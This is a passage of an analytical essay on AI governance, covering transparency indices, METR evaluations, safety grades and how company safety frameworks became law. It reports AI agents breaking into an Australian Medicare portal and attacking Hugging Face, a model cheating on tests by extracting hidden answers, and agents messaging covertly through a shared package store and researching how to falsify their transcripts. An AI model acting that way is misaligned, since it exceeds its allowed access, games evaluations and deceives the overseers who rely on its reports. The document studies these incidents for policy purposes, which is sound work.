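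Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three showed whether their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from a model having seen the answers. This pattern is roughly what one would expect when companies choose what to publish, since capability scores help sell a model and risk findings may expose the company to lawsuits.

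Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. The index counts disclosures and doesn't measure model safety, so a company could score well even if its disclosures reflect badly on it.

### The delay over Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, had to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates each step from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

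- **19 June (Australian time):** the agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after going back over old test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it.

OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for 54 days, then waited another 29 before telling the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That could justify waiting a few days, but it is a weak reason for waiting a month, and OpenAI has since abandoned it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it was better to inform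 people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, in which case the government couldn't have demanded an explanation.

The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found it about 36 hours later. It described how the agent had got in and said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and that rating went into the minister's briefing. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later spoke of "extreme concern" about it. Officials also had an interest in controlling the news. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent.

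OpenAI was not unusually slow compared with Services Australia, the agency it had breached. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator. In 117 of them, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome the requirement. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days, but it would not shorten the 54 days before them unless it also required developers to check what their agents had been doing, which is another form of the duty to test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because it was reviewing past incidents after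 its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face.

### Developers' reasons for withholding

Developers usually defend secrecy by citing security, trade secrets or privacy. All three are sometimes good reasons, but developers tend to withhold more than these reasons justify.

Security is the most convincing of these reasons, but it justifies withholding details that would help an attacker, not a bare score such as the 60%. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies gave enough detail about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for saying less elsewhere.

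Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. A rival could learn from a developer's training data or use of computing power, and companies have invested enormous sums in both. IBM nevertheless disclosed that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build, and Writer gave a similar figure for its own. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as evidence that transparency is largely a matter of choice. That goes a little too far, because IBM and Writer sell to businesses that may value openness, and the two companies probably have less to lose than one at the frontier. But one company declined to take part, saying that this sort of transparency doesn't suit firms with business customers, and the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

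Developers may also cite commercial secrecy when their concern is legal risk. A developer facing copyright claims has a reason not to list its training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Withholding the list is understandable, but it protects the company from its critics more than from its competitors.

No company gives detailed figures for how much people use its main model. Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations with a chatbot, but it doesn't explain withholding usage totals, which needn't identify anyone. Anthropic has published aggregate findings from a million conversations, which shows that developers can release useful information and still protect users.

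A developer with a sound reason to keep something from the public could often still tell a regulator in confidence, or at least state what it is withholding and why. Companies already get credit in the index for something similar, when they lack certain information but name whoever holds it. However, what a developer tells officials may not stay confidential. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached journalists, and a company that expects the same may tell officials less unless the law requires it to report. Where developers have the right to redact an outside evaluator's report, readers again can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

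## How outside organisations produce evidence for policy

Officials who don't want to rely on a developer's own account need somebody else to collect the facts. Nonprofits and evaluators do this by measuring what models can do, investigating companies and incidents, grading companies against each other, and condensing research into recommendations. Officials and companies often cite the results, but a citation is weak evidence of influence. A legislator can quote a report to support a bill she would have written anyway, and a company can thank an evaluator without changing its practices.

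### Measuring what models can do

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which tries to express a model's ability as a length of time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem it is meant to solve. Models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, so researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

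METR put several sets of tasks on one scale by estimating how long a skilled person takes to do each task. The shortest take a second or so, and the longest are research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1 would complete 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks.

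The two hours are human working time, not how long the model runs. The figure comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems with a clear goal, so it can't show that the model could do two hours of a lawyer's or nurse's work. Second Thoughts says people widely misread the first results as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. A revision in January 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the trend since 2024 then looked much faster, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision. Even the slower rate matters to legislators, because a law may take two years to come into force, and in that time a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold.

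The measurement became much less certain in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

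| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it had little data to constrain the curve. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

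If a law had imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, those duties would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under either alternative method but not under METR's standard one. The standard method is reasonable for a customer who wants the work done as instructed, but an official worried about losing control of a model might care more about what it can achieve by breaking the rules.

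METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

METR carried out its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's account of it. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

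It is hard to say whether the evaluation changed anything at OpenAI, because METR found that the model fell short of the threshold and OpenAI could carry on as planned. Outsiders can't tell from that result whether the company would have listened to an unfavourable one. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with American and British government bodies. Officials therefore see its measurements, but this doesn't show that a time horizon has changed any official's decision.

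METR itself is becoming less confident in this kind of evidence. In an update of 20 November 2026, it described abilities relevant to AI research as rapidly improving and increasingly hard to measure.

### Investigating companies and incidents

METR began to assess whole companies because test scores don't show how a company uses its models internally or whether anyone is monitoring them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

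According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

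OpenAI therefore had a warning. Seven weeks after the report was published, its agents began to organise without its knowledge, in the episode that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Any changes OpenAI had made after the report were not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI then brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises but invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. The visits totalled six days. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents'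 actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had been testing agents' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents attacked the firm directly.

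The agents also made the investigators' work harder by researching how to falsify their own transcripts. They succeeded in places in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

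They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that this pressure, which was separate from redaction, affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their claims. The facts about the agents are probably more reliable than the warm remarks about OpenAI's cooperation.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. This is decent evidence that the investigators affected how OpenAI explained the attack, but much weaker evidence that they changed what OpenAI did, since remedies were outside the assessment's scope. The publication by Wijk and colleagues did not lead OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach, which the company had found at least two weeks earlier. The European Commission later questioned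 OpenAI about recent incidents, but the attack itself would have been reason enough.

The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR has asked developers to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

METR's work on Anthropic shows more clearly how a reviewer can affect a company. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would automate its own research. METR (2026) responded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and badly framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers.

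METR also wrote a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is about as direct a sign as outsiders usually get that a reviewer has altered a company's document, although METR kept its main objections.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did discuss how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of it. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public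 version "overall understates" the acceleration, a conclusion nobody could have reached from that version alone.

METR's own estimate appeared on 5 November, after an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers had the test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, data on computing power and about 15 staff interviews. They found that scores on Anthropic's index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

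Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could also turn out too low if more automation speeds up the work further.

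In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates, saying that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole would not necessarily be moving 12 times as fast. For example, if researchers spend half of a project on their own work and half waiting for experiments to finish, making their own work 12 times as fast without shortening the wait makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

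Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lists what METR could and couldn't discuss, and METR's agreement allowed it to say whether findings depended on redacted material. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Neither reason rules out showing the full version to a government in confidence, and Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

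In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions about acceleration matched his own. He promised new safety measures and, within weeks, a company analysis that would include where Anthropic stood against its safety framework.

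The promise came in direct response to METR, though Anthropic may have already planned the analysis. The assessment can't explain everything Anthropic did that autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September, nearly eight weeks before METR published. METR's researchers were already working inside the company by then and may have discussed early findings with its staff, so they could have influenced the call privately. McCandlish also said that Anthropic's embedded evaluators were a separate project.

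### Grading the companies

Few officials will read a long technical report on each company, and a rating means they don't have to. The Future of Life Institute has graded developers since 2024. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers grade each company from the evidence, and the institute uses the American grade-point scale, where a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0.

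| Company | Score | July 2026 | Previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences between companies. OpenAI dropped a grade but missed a C+ by only 0.02, so its conduct may not have become noticeably worse. Anthropic nearly earned a B−. The grades for each area are more informative. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed that area.

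These grades involve much more judgement than the yes-or-no indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Reviewers can therefore consider how good a policy is as well as whether it exists, but two careful panels could disagree. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so a company might object that the grader isn't impartial. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

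Meta looks like the company most likely to have responded to a poor grade. It failed the first edition, according to an IEEE Spectrum article copied in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and has since risen to a D+. But a company that expected new laws in California and Europe had other reasons to write safety policies, so the higher grade doesn't show that embarrassment led to the change.

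Other evidence suggests that the index has little influence on the companies it ranks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic still kept its first place and its C+. The index may still help officials and journalists who want a quick comparison.

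### Turning research into recommendations

Besides adding new evidence through measurements, investigations and ratings, outside experts can bring together what researchers already know and work out what a government should do about it. The most important example of such a synthesis in American AI policy began in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by State Senator Scott Wiener. He did so partly because he thought the bill lacked a proper analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he then convened a group of academics and other experts to supply one.

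The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued its final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on empirical research, historical cases and simulations, and proposes an approach of "trust but verify". Its recommendations include transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes (National Law Review, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, 2025), as well as protection for whistleblowers and audits by independent third parties (Pasadena Now, *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation*, 2025).

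Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, that September. It included provisions on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and required a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. It did not require independent audits.

Legislators credited the group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for members before they voted, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Most think tanks can't show such a strong link between their work and a bill, but the statement doesn't prove that each provision came from the report.

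SB 53 already protected whistleblowers when the state senate passed it on 28 May (Inside Global Tech, 2025), so California's final report can't have been the source of that protection. Legislators added the transparency and incident-reporting duties after the report appeared, which fits the claim that it caused them. But SB 1047 had contained similar duties the year before, so Wiener had little need for experts to suggest them. New York's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June, five days before the final California report.

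The group's report probably helped to get the transparency rules enacted, though it didn't invent them. Newsom had just vetoed a bill of Wiener's, and it would have been awkward for him to reject a narrower one that followed his own experts' advice. He could also sign the narrower bill without appearing to reverse himself. Still, he might have signed a similar bill without the report.

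## How company safety frameworks became law

The main duty in SB 53 is older than the bill and the expert report behind it. In 2023 an evaluator and a developer began promoting the idea that an AI company should say in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it would do if they appeared. Versions of this norm now appear in a European code of practice and the laws of two American states. Under the early versions, a company was also supposed to stop if it couldn't keep a dangerous model safe, but the American laws don't require this.

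### The 2023 proposal

The clearest early statement of the norm is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published in September 2023 under its old name, ARC Evals. METR wanted each developer to write down which capabilities its current protections couldn't handle, what those protections were, how it would test for the capabilities, how it would respond if it found them, and how outsiders could tell whether it was keeping its commitments.

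METR illustrated this with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that reliably stopped users from getting such help, and security that stopped thieves from copying the model. It shouldn't deploy the model without those safeguards, even to its own staff, and if it lacked that security, it should avoid developing more models with the same abilities until its security improved.

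The commitment to stop had one exception from the beginning. A developer might continue if it thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks by racing ahead and if it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

A conditional pause was easier to agree on than an immediate one. People who wanted to halt AI development expected the tests to reveal danger soon, while people who thought worries about its dangers were premature expected development to continue, so both groups could support the policy and let the test results settle their disagreement. This approach only works if the tests are good, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new.

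According to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, with four AI Safety Levels that called for stricter protections as models became more capable. Politicians also picked up the idea early. METR's page cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary.

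Some people criticized responsible scaling policies (RSPs). elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a list of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, includes Dario Amodei's remarks about Anthropic's policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit and a critique that called such policies "risk management done wrong". In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. Some readers worried that people would see voluntary policies as a good replacement for law. In October, METR edited its page to say that it didn't intend them "as a substitute for regulation".

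OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Two of the biggest developers had now adopted the norm, but each had chosen its own categories and levels, so outsiders couldn't easily compare the three policies.

Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame its proposal, defends this sort of tentativeness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares the frameworks to an early version of a software product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argues that AI risk management could take decades to mature, and that waiting for a rigorous version could mean tolerating high risk. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, but a company that is free to revise its promises can also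 weaken them.

### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, as three developers were already doing. The companies, which came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were to publish the frameworks before the next summit, in France. By February 2025, the UK government had added more companies to the list of signatories.

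The Seoul text was stricter about stopping than METR's proposal. The companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text made no exception for a race with rivals. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt.

The rest of the text was vaguer, which probably helped to attract so many signatures. Companies would consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", could change their approach if they explained why, and faced no penalty in the text for breaking their commitments. Each company would also set its own thresholds, and could set them so high that no model would ever reach them. Governments seem to have seen this problem. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries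 agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds. The European and American texts that followed still leave the thresholds to developers.

### Europe adds outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act gave company safety frameworks legal weight through its voluntary code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for the few companies whose models the law treats as a systemic risk. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of the chapter, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* includes a statement from them.

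Under the code, a developer must write a safety framework and decide how much risk it will tolerate before it deploys a model. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* describes the assessment just before release. The developer compares each risk with tiers set in advance and estimates how far its safeguards reduce that risk. After allowing for mistakes in its tests and for people getting around the safeguards, it weighs the result against its criteria for acceptable risk.

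The biggest gain was a requirement for outside evaluation. *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that this requirement stayed in the final version despite earlier discussions about removing it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The first exemption could matter a lot while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

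It is less clear whether the code will affect what companies do outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that it will, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. But a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Outside Europe, the code is therefore more likely to affect safeguards built into the model than paperwork.

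### California and New York

The findings at the start of the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. Another finding copies a whole sentence from Bommasani and colleagues, including its phrase about recognising "leading safety practices". Legislators can write findings to justify a decision they have already made, but these passages are good evidence that California's legislators knew about the companies' practice and built on it.

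SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and manages models that only its own staff use. A company can now break the law by ignoring its own policy, which was impossible when the policies were voluntary.

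However, the law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop when a model crosses one. The company only has to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy. It can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in early 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Fines can't exceed $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

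Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed that blueprint, although its own bill was originally much stricter. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have banned them from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as a weapon or an autonomous crime that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. A court could have applied that standard even if the company's own policy allowed the deployment.

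By the time legislators passed the bill in June, they had dropped the audit requirement but kept the ban. The version the New York State Senate approved allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about the ban, since a developer can't be sure beforehand what a court will find unreasonable. However, courts apply similar standards in many other fields.

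Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the whole text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's list of framework topics and its finding about best practice almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: a revenue test to decide which companies have the extra duties, lower fines ($1 million, then $3 million) and a later start, in January 2027. The new text also omits the earlier version's ban on deployment, a change not on that list.

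New York's law goes further than California's in some respects. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", and they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will oversee the law.

### What survived from one text to the next

The table follows three parts of the norm. It gives New York's law twice because the amendment changed it so much.

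| Text | Capability thresholds | Outside evaluation | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Developer names specific warning signs | Outsiders can check and criticise | Pause until protections improve, with an exception if rivals race ahead |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developer sets them, with input from governments and others | Developer considers it "as appropriate" | Don't develop or deploy if risks can't stay below the thresholds |
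| EU code, 2025 | Developer compares risks with tiers set before release | Required, with two exemptions | Weigh remaining risk against preset criteria before release |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developer describes how it sets them | Developer describes how it uses third parties | None, but developer must follow its own framework |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | None required, but developer describes its tests for unreasonable risk | None required | Don't deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk |
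| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, but "in detail" | None, but developer must follow its own framework |

Thresholds survived almost everywhere, probably because they place little burden on a company that can choose its own. Stopping could cost a developer months of sales, and the American laws now require it only to the extent that the company's own framework does.

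The imagined developer from earlier has a model that beat trained biologists at laboratory troubleshooting. Suppose red-teamers now find an easy way around the model's safeguards, and the company can't fix the problem before its planned release date.

Under METR's proposal the company should wait, and under the Seoul commitments it has promised to wait, but neither is legally binding. Under New York's bill as passed in June 2025, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. Under SB 53, the release is illegal if the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model. If it promised only to consider the risks and benefits, it can consider them and go ahead. On a literal reading of the law, the company could even replace the first promise with the second, release the model, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

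A developer that makes a firm promise takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids, so careful lawyers will tend to recommend vague promises. Publicity partly offsets this incentive, because customers and journalists can see when a company removes a promise.

### Was there a tipping point?

Finnemore and Sikkink's model of how norms spread fits the early history fairly well. METR and Anthropic were the norm entrepreneurs, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early adopters. Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only developers with well-known frameworks. They made up less than a fifth of the 16 companies that signed commitments there, below the third that the model usually requires for a norm to spread widely, but they were three of the most important companies in the field. Within 16 months of the summit, California's legislators were describing frameworks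 as best practice.

But the sudden increase happened at a summit, where two governments announced the signatures and the text gave companies a deadline. The companies may have signed to please the host governments rather than because their competitors had frameworks. One could check by looking for companies that adopted frameworks after December 2023 but before the governments began negotiating, when only their peers were setting an example.

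A few experts also worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU code and reviewed a draft of the California report, as did Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Anka Reuel was a vice-chair for the code and helped write the California report. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, later led the guide to implementing SB 53. These people look like norm brokers in the sense used earlier, although their overlapping roles don't prove that they carried any particular clause from one document to another.

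California legislated partly because some developers weren't reporting properly, which suggests that the law came before every developer had internalised the norm. Elsewhere, the language has spread more widely than the legal duties. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

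Adoption clearly changed what companies published, but there is less evidence that it changed how they behaved. Anthropic and Mistral, which ranked first and last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, were both original Seoul signatories. The index covers much more than frameworks and can't show how these companies would have behaved without the Seoul commitments, but signing evidently didn't bring them all up to a common standard.

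Frameworks have at least given outsiders something to check. METR could compare its findings with OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's early-warning threshold because the companies had defined them. Neither company had to invite such criticism in 2022. However, the four top-ranked companies have since weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, the part of the norm that would have changed their conduct most.

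### Did developers adopt frameworks to avoid stricter rules?

A more cynical explanation is that developers wanted to show that they could regulate themselves before governments regulated them. A California senator and a British minister were already discussing responsible scaling when the first policies appeared, so the companies knew that rules might be coming. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with the explanation that developers were worried about their models, since METR and others were publicising the dangers at the same time.

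It is hard to tell from public statements whether AI companies adopted voluntary safety policies to avoid regulation. METR hoped from the start that these policies would be a testbed for regulation, and Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill, which seems inconsistent with trying to avoid regulation. But a company loses little by supporting a law that requires what it already does, and such a law may take the place of a harsher one.

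The frameworks' effects are easier to judge than the companies' motives in 2023. The frameworks didn't prevent legislation. New York's legislators passed a ban on dangerous deployments in June 2025, when the leading developers all had frameworks. But when Hochul wanted something more specific, California's version of the companies' own practice was available to replace the ban, so the frameworks probably made New York's law milder. In California they may have had the opposite effect, because after the veto of SB 1047 legislators might have struggled to pass anything that didn't start from an accepted practice.

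A researcher studying the companies' motives would want the memos and board papers from the months before each company adopted its framework. A recommendation to publish a framework in order to prevent legislation would be strong evidence of a political motive. Papers that discussed only test results and security would support the other explanation, though executives might have avoided putting a political reason in writing.

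The dates of later changes could also help show whether frameworks were mainly a defence against regulation. If they were, companies should have cut them back once a mild law had passed or a strict one had failed. The retreat from pause commitments fits that prediction, but it also fits competition, which METR had worried about in 2023. If competition was the cause, the cuts should follow rivals' releases more closely than they follow votes and vetoes, and they should fall mostly on promises that slow a company down. A company worried only about regulation would have less reason to keep even the promises that were easy to keep.

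The most useful evidence would be a record of a company delaying a release because of its framework when no bill was pending and nobody outside the company would have known.

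## How codes, standards and voluntary accords are negotiated

Most of the texts that spread safety frameworks were negotiated, and who gets their way in a negotiation depends partly on who writes the first draft, who can afford to attend, and whether anyone important can walk away. A European code, a technical standard and a pledge from a White House lunch differ a lot in these respects.

### The EU code of practice

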